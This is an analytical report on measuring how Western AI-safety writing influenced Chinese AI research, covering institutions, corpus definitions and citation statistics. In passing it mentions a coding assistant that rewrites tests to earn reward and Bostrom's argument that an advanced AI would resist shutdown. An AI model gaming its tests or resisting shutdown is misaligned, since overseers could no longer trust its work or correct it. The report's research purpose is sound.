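# Measuring the influence of Western AI-safety writing on Chinese AI research

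## The two research communities and what "influence" means

Chinese companies and universities now build AI systems close to the most capable in the world, and a growing number of Chinese researchers publish on how such systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada produced most of the early books and papers on this subject, in English. People disagree about how far that writing shaped the Chinese work, and most who have taken a side have relied on impressions rather than measurements.

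AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether from accident, misuse or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Alignment (in Chinese 对齐, *duiqi*) is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. For example, a programming assistant rewarded whenever software passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Frontier AI safety is the part of AI safety that deals only with the most capable general-purpose models.

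Usage is looser than these definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats "AI safety" as an umbrella term for worries about catastrophic risk in particular. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so Jeffrey Ding uses "Safety/Security" in the title of a government think tank's report that he translates in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

"Western" is also a term of convenience. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior Chinese researchers, uses the word with some reservations. The people the word describes are mostly in the US and Britain, with some in Canada and Europe, and they change jobs and cities so often that little can be inferred from their nationality. "Chinese" has the same problem to a lesser degree. One of the essay's three scientists spent over a decade at IBM in the United States,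 and another spent two years at the University of Illinois.

Four Western texts come up repeatedly in accounts of which AI-safety ideas reached China. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that people might be unable to correct a machine much more intelligent than themselves, because almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist a shutdown. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned the general worry into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could run experiments on, such as a system that games its reward or breaks things its instructions never mentioned. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for general readers. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines that remain uncertain about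 what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction. A 2021 paper from Peking University draws on Bostrom, Tegmark and "Concrete Problems".

### The Chinese institutions

The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory are state-backed research labs central to AI in their respective cities. BAAI dates from 2018. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, is a Peking University professor who has written about machines surpassing people since 2015, and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. But Logogram points out that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, began discussing AI safety publicly more recently, but his lab runs one of the largest and best clusters of safety research in the country. A study based on speeches could therefore rank the two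 labs in the opposite order from one based on paper counts.

Peking University and Tsinghua University are China's leading universities, including in AI. Tsinghua's senior figures include Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China in the late 1970s; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

On the government side, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests commercial models against its own safety benchmark. TC260, the country's main standards committee for AI safety, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. A third had appeared by September 2026, when Concordia AI analysed it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026, chaired by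 Zhou Bowen, with vice-chairs including officials from CAICT and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The same few institutions recur often. BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and both universities are also founding members of China's AI safety association, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

Much of this comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing whose newsletters and yearly reports supply a large part of what English-language readers know about Chinese safety research. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), for instance, reports nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the preceding half-year and identifies 11 research groups behind a substantial portion of them. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, is also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, according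 to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Concordia also promotes the field it measures, by translating alignment writing into Chinese and organising lectures by Western researchers. Tse made the political case in *Time* magazine, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*

Concordia helps Western ideas reach China and also publishes the figures on how far they have spread. It has an interest in the field looking healthy, and its count of "frontier safety papers" depends on its own judgement about what to include. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Concordia reports unflattering things as well. It noted, for example, that the test results CAICT published during 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, a narrower range than the year before.

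### Four levels of influence

In this report, influence means a difference that earlier writing made to later work. Resemblance between the two is much easier to find, but it is only weak evidence of influence.

A case from Shanghai shows the difference between them. Zhou Bowen has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same pace, so that a line plotting one against the other climbs at 45 degrees. Shortly before he introduced it in a speech, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a widely read post with a similar graph, with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other. Logogram concludes only that METR's work may have influenced him, which seems as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The timing fits and the graphs look alike, but anyone who thinks that safety lags behind capability might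 plot one against the other. A citation, an early draft or a remark by Zhou would settle the question.

"Influence" also runs together several things that can come apart, and it helps to separate four levels.

*Awareness* means that people read the earlier work. The Chinese evidence for awareness is good. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) collects 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four recent Western essays on advanced AI. It estimates that Chinese coverage of two of them, "AI 2027" and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", probably reached more than a million readers each. These were readers of technology news and question-and-answer sites. Some of them must be AI researchers, but we can't tell from the view counts how many.

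*Use* means that later researchers took methods or data from the earlier work. By 2023 Chinese labs working on how to make models do what their makers intend relied mostly on variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, had published an influential version in 2017. The Chinese labs did borrow the technique, but this is weak evidence that they also accepted the safety argument, because the same technique makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork-R1 presents a similar problem. Zhou has described the model as part of a shift from making AI safe to making safe AI, but Logogram finds that its training does not obviously differ in any fundamental way from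 the standard recipe for frontier language models. A lab can draw heavily on Western AI research while taking little from the safety literature.

*Agenda* means that the earlier work set the problems that the later work addresses. In February 2026 CAICT released the second version of its safety benchmark. The original covered harmful content, adversarial attacks and the safety of applications. The new version added, among other things, a category for frontier risks, which includes self-awareness in models, deception and loss of control. English-language alignment writers had worried about all three for years, so CAICT appears to have taken up part of their agenda. However, Concordia AI, which reported the change, does not trace it to any Western text, and CAICT's staff could have become concerned about deception after observing it in their own tests. The tests CAICT announced for the first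 half of 2026 cover only part of the new list, so even this agenda may have influenced the written benchmark more than the testing itself.

*Conduct* means that the earlier work changed what people built or released. This level matters most to anyone worried about the harm itself, and the evidence for it is thinnest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports a possible example: Z.ai, a Beijing company, delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who has them can run the model and strip out its safeguards.) A Western safety researcher would approve of that decision, but no evidence ties it to Western safety writing, and concern about regulators or the company's reputation would explain it just as well. The wider pattern does not suggest influence either. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese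 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) described Chinese labs pressing on, and tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks, while some American labs slowed their releases over security risks.

The levels of influence don't have to occur in order. An engineer can use a method without having read the argument that led to it, and a company can change a release because a regulator read something that nobody at the company has read.

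### Four rival answers

People who have looked at the question tend to give one of four answers. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what Chinese safety research would look like today if the Western literature had never existed.

On one view, Chinese work on AI safety derives almost entirely from Western work. The bluntest statement of this view comes from LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early English-language discussion of alignment. In the spring of 2023, a pseudonymous contributor writing from China looked through the Chinese forums on AI safety and reported that most members were expatriates or people living abroad, that most posts were in English, and that the posts mainly repeated or translated Western concepts. *AI Safety in China*, a follow-up published that May, began by describing AI safety as "almost nonexistent in China". The writer's best guess was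 that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in the field, most of them expatriates.

These are one observer's impressions, and the headcount is openly a guess. It fits poorly with Concordia's figure of nearly 15 papers a month only a year later, even allowing for fast growth and a generous definition. People who quote the post also tend to miss that if the derivative community consisted of a few dozen people, most of them foreigners, then Western safety writing had barely touched Chinese AI research at that point. The post is evidence of copying on a very small scale, and it suggests that Western writing had little influence on Chinese AI research as a whole. Duff, with three more years of material, is more optimistic, writing that Western authors "have more impact on Chinese AI safety discussions than they may think."

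The second answer is that Chinese researchers would have come to worry about AI risk anyway, because they face the same technology. Logogram comes closest to this view. The essay is partly a reply to people who assume that China has no debate about AI risk. One of them, the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, told a Congressional hearing in 2025 of his "suspicion" that "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC". The writer calls the assumption "quite silly", arguing that people everywhere get anxious when the world changes around them in ways they can't control, and that Chinese scientists have voiced this anxiety for years, mostly in Chinese and to Chinese audiences.

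The best evidence is Huang Tiejun's 2015 article on the "superbrain". He argued that nothing fundamental prevents machines from matching or surpassing the human brain, listed their advantages (they can run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves), and admitted that he did not know whether people would meet "angels or devils". Zhang Bo had different reasons for concern. He had long complained that systems built on deep learning are brittle and opaque. In 2022 he told a conference that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots rivalled them in intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. His argument differs from Bostrom's. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, discussing how Chinese views have changed, likewise attributes the change largely to the development of the technology.

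None of this establishes independence, though. Huang's article came out a year after *Superintelligence*, discusses some of the same topics, and ends with a line from Alan Turing in Classical Chinese. The Logogram essay says that Chinese researchers have heard the predictions of doom and that the younger ones follow the English-language debate on X. It claims that the concern is sincere and widely shared, which can be true even with a good deal of Western influence on the form it takes.

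A third group thinks Chinese safety work would exist without the Western literature but would have different content, because Chinese institutions adopt the foreign ideas that serve their own purposes. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese regulators as "willing to learn from and adapt ideas from abroad", whether from a friendly country or a hostile one. His essay for CIRSD traces China's AI rules back through party ideology, international discussion and debate among Chinese scholars. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) takes a darker view of the same process. It argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength constrain scientists and companies, and that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies."

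Uptake has been uneven, as one would expect if borrowing is selective. When TC260 revised its framework in 2025, it added a warning, familiar in the West, that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it also expanded its discussion of falling demand for labour, a concern for any government with a large workforce and not one drawn particularly from the alignment literature. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the event unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" (失控) in a speech on AI, apparently for the first time. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in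 DigiChina's *Forum*, doubts that the phrase shows concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Most of this evidence concerns regulators and officials, however, and researchers may borrow differently.

The remaining answer is that influence now runs in both directions. Nobody seems to defend this view explicitly, and the case for it rests mostly on who takes part in joint work. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a steering committee on which Russell, Tegmark and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio serve with Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Brian Tse. The contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) describes Chinese policy figures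 whose efforts developed through both international discussion of frontier risks and distinctly domestic priorities. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries.

A shared committee is evidence that Chinese and Western researchers are in contact, but a consensus between them may mean only that their views are similar. To show that influence runs both ways, someone has to find an idea that began in China and changed what Western researchers did. One candidate is "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Chinese policy habit of preparing for the worst case first, which several leading Chinese experts have applied to AI. Citations could show whether Western authors have taken it up.

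## Choosing which papers, authors and languages to count

Counting citations or comparing texts requires a corpus, or set of documents, and the choice of corpus can greatly affect the result. By one published count, Chinese institutions produced about 18 papers a month on AI safety in 2024. Figures from another source imply roughly ten times as many. Neither figure is a mistake. Most of the gap probably comes from how each organisation defines AI safety, but the languages and kinds of document they cover also matter, as does what makes a paper "Chinese".

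### Broad and narrow definitions

The larger figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. Its current table shows 6,772 AI safety articles from China for 2019 to 2024, or about 94 a month. Chinese output grew by 365% over those years, so the average understates the later months. If growth was steady, China produced about 2,100 articles in 2024, or close to 180 a month.

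ETO defines AI safety broadly. An earlier ETO post, *The state of global AI safety research*, identifies clusters of work on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. A researcher who only works on explaining the outputs of medical classifiers could appear in this corpus many times without ever encountering the arguments of Bostrom or Russell. In a corpus this broad, Western writing about loss of control will look marginal in China, and it would probably look marginal in the United States too.

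Building a corpus by keyword doesn't avoid the problem. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote search queries for eleven areas, from AI ethics to reward hacking, and adjusted them until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. That is a reasonable check for irrelevant results, but it doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. They left out verifiability, the study of how to prove that a system behaves as specified, because every query for it returned too many irrelevant papers. So their picture of the field depends partly on which topics are easy to search for.

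The smaller figure comes from Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, which covered only papers on "frontier" models, primarily large general-purpose models and AI for scientific research. Concordia AI excluded papers on military weapons and on the security of model weights, data and buildings. It included papers on misuse, such as using a model to plan a cyberattack, and on robustness, meaning a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail.

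Concordia acknowledges that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. The exclusion affects its findings as well as its totals. The report describes Chinese research on interpretability (explaining what goes on inside a model) as relatively lacking, and notes that this is partly because much of this work uses models too small to qualify. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that Chinese researchers neglect interpretability.

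Concordia's definition also makes influence harder to measure. Concordia took its scope from the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit and adapted its research categories from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks, so papers enter the database because they address problems that British and American institutions had already named. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an American podcast's account of a visit to the field, describes the papers as "near one-to-one analogs of Western work". That may well be right, but some of the likeness could come from how Concordia selected the papers. A paper that developed Zhang Bo's complaint about brittle systems in its own terms, using a small model, could easily be left out.

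The two definitions also give different impressions of who does the research. ETO's list of the ten most prolific companies includes Tencent with 162 articles, Alibaba with 125 and Baidu with 76, which makes Chinese industry look quite active. Concordia, using its narrower definition, found only two private-company laboratories among China's key safety groups in May 2024, and five by the end of that year.

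### What a search for *anquan* brings in

The double meaning of *anquan* makes the definition harder to apply. The obvious Chinese search term for AI safety is 人工智能安全, "AI *anquan*". Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the word can cover anything from extreme risks to the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. China's first two AI-specific regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to complete *anquan* evaluations meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. A keyword search would return papers about those evaluations alongside papers that test whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon.

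Many documents belong on both sides. In February 2024 TC260, the standards committee, published a technical document on assessing generative AI. Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that it concentrates on content that violates "core socialist values", on discrimination and on commercial violations. The document also mentions long-term risks, including deceptiveness and self-replication. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests models for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Factual errors can also count as safety problems. CAICT's safety benchmark includes the hallucination tests mentioned in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

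Searching English translations hides the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". When the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, the official English version used "safety", whereas the English versions of some earlier documents had used "security". A count of "AI safety" in official translations would rise at that point, partly because of a translator's decision. In the English version that Concordia AI gives, TC260's priorities for 2026 include both "agent safety" and "AI data security", but the Chinese is almost certainly *anquan* in both places.

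Reading the surrounding text does work. Sheehan noted that the 2024 clause in the party's decision appears in a subsection on public security governance, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covers content produced by generative AI. He concluded that the leadership was thinking of large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship, though he couldn't tell which threats. This method is slow and requires people who read Chinese well. But dropping *anquan* and searching only for narrower terms such as 对齐 (alignment) would miss anyone who wrote about dangerous AI before those terms became common.

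### Chinese-language papers and unpublished work

ETO describes its current corpus as English-language. In its earlier post, it gives a more exact rule, that an article must have an English title or abstract. This excludes articles published solely in Chinese, and ETO warns that the omission could affect its figures for Chinese authors. But many Chinese journals print an English abstract, so a paper written in Chinese can still qualify.

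The natural place to look for the missing work is CNKI, the main commercial database of Chinese journals and theses. Nobody seems to have published a count of CNKI papers using either ETO's or Concordia's definition of AI safety, so it is unknown how much work is missing. An English-only corpus probably overstates how much Chinese researchers as a whole draw on Western writing, because those who write for English-language conferences have to read the English-language literature and satisfy reviewers who know it. Researchers who write only in Chinese have less reason to do either.

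Searching CNKI alone would be no better, because the strongest Chinese machine-learning groups publish much of their best work in English, and a CNKI search for *anquan* would return many papers on network engineering and media regulation. It seems best to search both CNKI and English-language sources and keep the results separate, since the larger set would dominate a combined corpus.

Journals and conferences also leave out much relevant work. Juric and colleagues warned that a considerable amount of interesting AI safety work appeared only as preprints or in blog posts and their comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, had decided not to publish most of its research. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. A database that indexes only formal publications will miss a Chinese laboratory's blog post, and it may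 also miss a Chinese paper's reference to a LessWrong post.

Influence on companies is even harder to detect. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. The companies may have tested more in private. If Western writing has changed how Alibaba or DeepSeek checks a model before release, a corpus of papers will mostly miss it. The figures have no American equivalent, so they don't show whether Chinese companies are unusually secretive.

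### Deciding which papers are Chinese

Most counts classify papers by their authors' employers. ETO counts an article as Chinese if at least one author is affiliated with an organisation in China, although the notes to its table confusingly refer to "author nationality". In its spring 2024 report, Concordia required a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", which takes more judgement to apply. Its later review refers to papers by "Chinese institutions".

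The employer rule is hard to apply to multinational companies. Microsoft Research Asia has an American owner, but its main laboratory is in Beijing. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but researchers in the United States did the safety work for which Concordia put it on its list of key groups. Concordia includes both. A rule based on where people work would keep Microsoft's laboratory and drop ByteDance's team, and a rule based on ownership would do the reverse. ETO lists Microsoft as an American company with 326 articles, and its table doesn't show how many of those came from Beijing. Analysts also need to decide whether to include Hong Kong. Concordia's survey of notable work includes a project led by a professor at the University of Hong Kong.

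Papers that Chinese and Western researchers write together are more of a problem, because they can inflate a measure of influence if they are counted with papers by people who work only in China. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2023) with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known Western scientists to warn about AI. Under ETO's rule, the paper counts as both Chinese and Western. If it cites Western safety writing heavily, that tells us very little about what Chinese researchers read, since several authors had helped to write that literature.

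Nationality would be a poor substitute for employment, because papers don't usually print it and guessing it from surnames would include Singaporeans, Taiwanese and Americans. Place of training is more useful but takes more work to find. Yao was born in China, spent thirty years at American universities and returned in 2004, so a rule based on careers could classify him either way. Someone could gather this information for a few dozen senior authors, but hardly for everyone who contributed to 6,772 articles.

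It is best to record where each author studied rather than select authors by it. If Chinese researchers who studied abroad cite Western safety writing much more than those who studied at home, that helps to explain how the ideas spread. A corpus limited to either group could not show the difference.

### Working through the Observatory's figures

ETO's two sets of figures show that a change in the data can easily be mistaken for a change in the research itself. In its earlier post, covering 2017 to 2022, ETO found about 30,000 AI safety articles, 40% with American authors and 12% with Chinese authors. In its current table, covering 2019 to 2024, the American share is 21% and the Chinese share is still 12%. Readers could easily take this to mean that the American share had nearly halved.

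The raw numbers don't fit that explanation. Forty per cent of 30,000 is about 12,000 American articles, while the current table has 11,829. The later period drops two early years and adds two recent ones, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the later period should contain considerably more American articles. Neither page gives the reason, but ETO has probably changed which articles it treats as AI safety, how it identifies authors' countries, or whether it calculates shares from all articles or only from those whose authors' countries it can identify.

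Some of the fall from 40% to 21% may still be real. American output grew the slowest of the ten countries in the table, so it must have shrunk relative to the output of the other nine. We can't tell from these figures how much of the fall that explains.

The choice of years matters for the same reason. Over the six years, the United States produced about 1.7 times as many articles as China. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the United States produced about 2,500 articles in 2024 and China about 2,100, a ratio of about 1.2.

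ETO also counts highly cited articles, which its earlier post defines as the most-cited 10% from each publication year. Dividing a country's number of highly cited articles by its total number of articles gives the share that is highly cited.

| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles | Proportion highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5% |
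| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19.4% |

China and the United States are nearly level on this measure, at about 14%. The United States averages more citations per article, 48.1 to China's 35.5, but that comparison is unfair to China, whose many recent papers have had less time to collect citations. Ranking papers within each year largely removes this problem. The earlier shares, in which 58% of top-cited articles had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors, put China ahead, at about 17% to 14.5%. So much seems to have changed between the two versions that I would not read much into either gap.

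Joint papers count for both countries, which makes their proportions more similar, and the table includes only Chinese papers visible in English. It also doesn't show which countries the citations came from, so a paper could reach the top group almost entirely through citations from its own country.

### Following the narrow count over time

Concordia's narrower count has risen quickly but unevenly. In its spring 2024 report, Concordia counted nearly 15 papers a month, up from about six over the preceding seven months. The later review gave averages of about seven a month for 2023 and 18 for 2024, with no clear rise during 2024. Concordia released the latest edition of *State of AI Safety in China* in July 2026. According to The Cognitive Revolution, its database was at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026.

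The podcast calls this a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023. Measured from Concordia's own figure of seven, the rise is seven- to ninefold, which is still very fast. There is no good American figure to compare with China's. The podcast's host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, a range too wide to show whether China is close behind or far behind.

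Counts of research groups depend even more on the inclusion rule. Concordia listed 13 key groups in October 2023 but only 11 the following May, although the number of papers had more than doubled. The list shrank because Concordia had begun requiring each group to have a senior author (one of the last two or three names on a paper) with at least three frontier safety papers. By December 2024, 24 groups met that standard.

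Many of the database's papers also come from a few institutions. Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The laboratory has also partnered with Concordia to write a framework for managing frontier AI risks, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* mentions. Neither fact is a reason to distrust the count, but if a result disappears when one laboratory's papers are removed, it describes that laboratory rather than Chinese AI research as a whole.

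### A procedure

A researcher starting now could reasonably proceed as follows.

1. Write down the definition of AI safety before searching, with a ruling on each awkward case: bias, content control, attacks on models, military systems. Apply the same rulings to Western papers.
2. Build two corpora, a broad one close to ETO's and a narrow one limited to serious harm from advanced systems. Don't limit the narrow one to large models, or to categories from a Western textbook.
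3. Search in English and Chinese, including CNKI, and keep papers that exist only in Chinese as a separate group.
4. Have two people who read Chinese sort a random sample of the *anquan* results independently, and publish how often they agreed. Then take a list of papers that clearly belong and check how many the search found. The first test catches irrelevant papers and the second catches missing ones.
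5. Assign papers by where the authors worked. Put joint Chinese–Western papers in their own group, and record each laboratory's owner and the senior authors' training separately.
6. Collect blog posts, company reports and forum discussions by hand, and don't add them to the paper totals.
7. Fix the years and the date of the data, and publish the list of documents so that others can move the boundaries.

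The researcher should then run every later measurement on both corpora and report both results, even if they differ. If Chinese papers cited Western safety writing heavily in the narrow corpus but hardly at all in the broad one, that would suggest that the writing reached a specialist community while most Chinese work on reliable or fair AI proceeded without it. Averaging the two results would hide this difference.

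## Counting citations across the border and correcting for size

Once researchers have a corpus, they can count how often Chinese papers cite Western ones. Authors cite work for many reasons, some of them trivial, so a citation alone doesn't prove influence. But if Chinese researchers hardly ever cite Western safety writing, it has probably not shaped their papers much. A raw count mostly reflects the size of the literature being cited. American institutions have published so much AI research that an author who chose references at random would still cite a lot of it.

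### The citation table and how to read it

The counts go into a table with a row for each citing country and a column for each cited country. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents one built from about 70,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Each cell gives the share of one country's references that go to another country's papers. In all ten of the countries that publish most, researchers seemed to cite papers from their own country more than papers from any other. They also cited American papers heavily, at about 18% of references, followed by British papers at 11% and German ones at just under 10%.

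These shares don't show that anyone favours American work, because Rungta and colleagues did not divide them by how much each country had published. The relative citation rate does that:

relative citation rate = (share of country A's references that go to country B) ÷ (country B's share of the papers that A could have cited)

A rate of 1 means A cites B as often as B's size predicts. Bakare and Lewison made a similar comparison in 2017 for six scientific fields, including astronomy, cancer and engineering. According to *The negative effects of citing with a national orientation* (2018), they found that scientists cite their compatriots more than their country's share of world output would predict. The tendency was stronger in fields of national interest and weakened between 1980 and 2010.

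The weak point of the relative citation rate is its denominator, because nobody has a list of the papers that an author could have cited. With only two countries, an odds ratio avoids the problem:

odds ratio = (Chinese citations of Chinese work × US citations of US work) ÷ (Chinese citations of US work × US citations of Chinese work)

The odds ratio is 1 if neither country prefers its own work. If American output doubles and everyone cites twice as much of it, the ratio stays the same, because US citations of US work are in the numerator and Chinese citations of US work are in the denominator. It also stays the same if one country's authors start writing longer reference lists. But the ratio is a single figure for both countries, so it can't show which of them has the stronger preference.

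### Chinese and American papers at NeurIPS

*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known measurement for AI. The researchers started with all 9,460 papers from the 2012 to 2021 meetings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They took the reference lists from Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers, and the authors' institutions from AMiner, a database run by a Chinese company.

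AMiner had no record of any author for 4,038 of the papers, which left 5,422. Zhao and colleagues then removed the laboratories of large multinationals such as Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Huawei, because the data rarely showed which office an author worked in. They also dropped papers from outside China, the United States and Europe, and papers whose authors worked in more than one of those regions. The final set had 1,792 papers, 19% of the original.

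| | Chinese work | US work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,792 papers | 34% | 60% |
| Share of references in Chinese papers | 21% | 34% |
| Share of references in US papers | 9% | 41% |

Dividing each country's share of the other's references by its share of the papers gives relative citation rates of 0.57 (34 ÷ 60) for Chinese citations of American work and 0.26 (9 ÷ 34) for American citations of Chinese work. Both are far below 1, but this does not by itself show mutual neglect, because the rates at which each country cited its own work were also below 1, at 0.62 for China and 0.68 for the United States. Nearly half of all references went to neither country's papers, presumably to work from Europe and elsewhere or to papers of unknown origin.

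So the cross-border rates should be compared with the home rates, not with 1. American papers cited Chinese work at well under half the rate at which they cited American work. Chinese papers cited American and Chinese work at almost the same rate (0.57 and 0.62).

The odds ratio is (21 × 41) ÷ (34 × 9), or about 2.8, so the odds that a reference goes to a Chinese paper rather than an American one are about 2.8 times as high in Chinese papers as in American papers. The two communities were clearly separate to some degree, but Chinese authors still cited American work more than Chinese work, at 34% of their references compared with 21%.

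Zhao and colleagues describe "two parallel communities, each producing work with limited impact on the other". That fairly describes the impact of Chinese work in the United States, but it seems too strong for American work, which supplied a third of the references in China.

American authors cited the European papers more often than the Chinese ones, even though the set contained about six times as many Chinese papers, so they were not simply ignoring foreign work.

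### The papers that authors could have cited

The NeurIPS study can be read as showing that the home preference was almost all American. That reading depends on using 34% and 60% as the two countries' shares of the citable literature, but those figures are their shares of the citing papers. Many of the cited papers were older or came from other venues, and the study notes that older papers are less likely to be Chinese.

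The sample also contains too many Chinese papers. Zhao and colleagues report that Chinese institutions produced 13.6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5% in 2021. Both figures are at most about half the Chinese share of the sample. AMiner probably covers researchers in China better than researchers elsewhere, as the study acknowledges. Excluding Google and Microsoft will also have removed many American papers.

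The next table applies different denominators to the same four percentages to show how the choice affects home preference. A country's home preference is the number of citations it gives per available home paper, divided by the number it gives per available paper from the other country. The first row uses the NeurIPS sample, and the second uses an invented pool in which American papers outnumber Chinese ones four to one. The third uses all AI publications in 2015, when China produced 17.0% of the world total and the United States 15.6%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025).

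| Chinese papers available per 100 US papers | Chinese home preference | US home preference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (NeurIPS sample) | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 25 (invented) | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 109 (all AI publications, 2015) | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The odds ratio is 2.8 in every row, but the explanation for it changes. In the first row the separation comes mostly from the Americans, and in the second it comes mostly from the Chinese. In the third, Chinese authors prefer American papers to Chinese ones. NeurIPS authors probably choose most of their references from other leading conferences, where American institutions had a large lead for most of the decade, so the second row may be closer to the truth than the third. If so, Chinese researchers did prefer Chinese work, and 0.57 and 0.62 are nearly equal only because the denominator is wrong.

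Excluding papers with authors in two regions also exaggerates the separation, because it removes the people most likely to cite across the border. But Zhao and colleagues point out that some American university labs consist largely of Chinese students, and the study counts their papers as American. If those students cite more Chinese work than their American colleagues do, the true divide is wider than 2.8. The study also combines ten years of papers, so it can't show whether the divide was growing.

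Removing the multinationals would be a particularly bad choice when measuring AI-safety research, because it would exclude Google DeepMind's papers, including its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Part of the odds ratio must reflect differences in subject rather than a preference for compatriots. Zhao and colleagues mention research on tracking many people through video, which is active in China but which many North American researchers avoid because of worries about biometric data. Researchers in that area will cite mostly Chinese papers even if they have no preference for compatriots. But subject can't explain all of it. Deep forests, a general-purpose alternative to neural networks from Nanjing University, had more than 600 citations by 2022, most of them Chinese.

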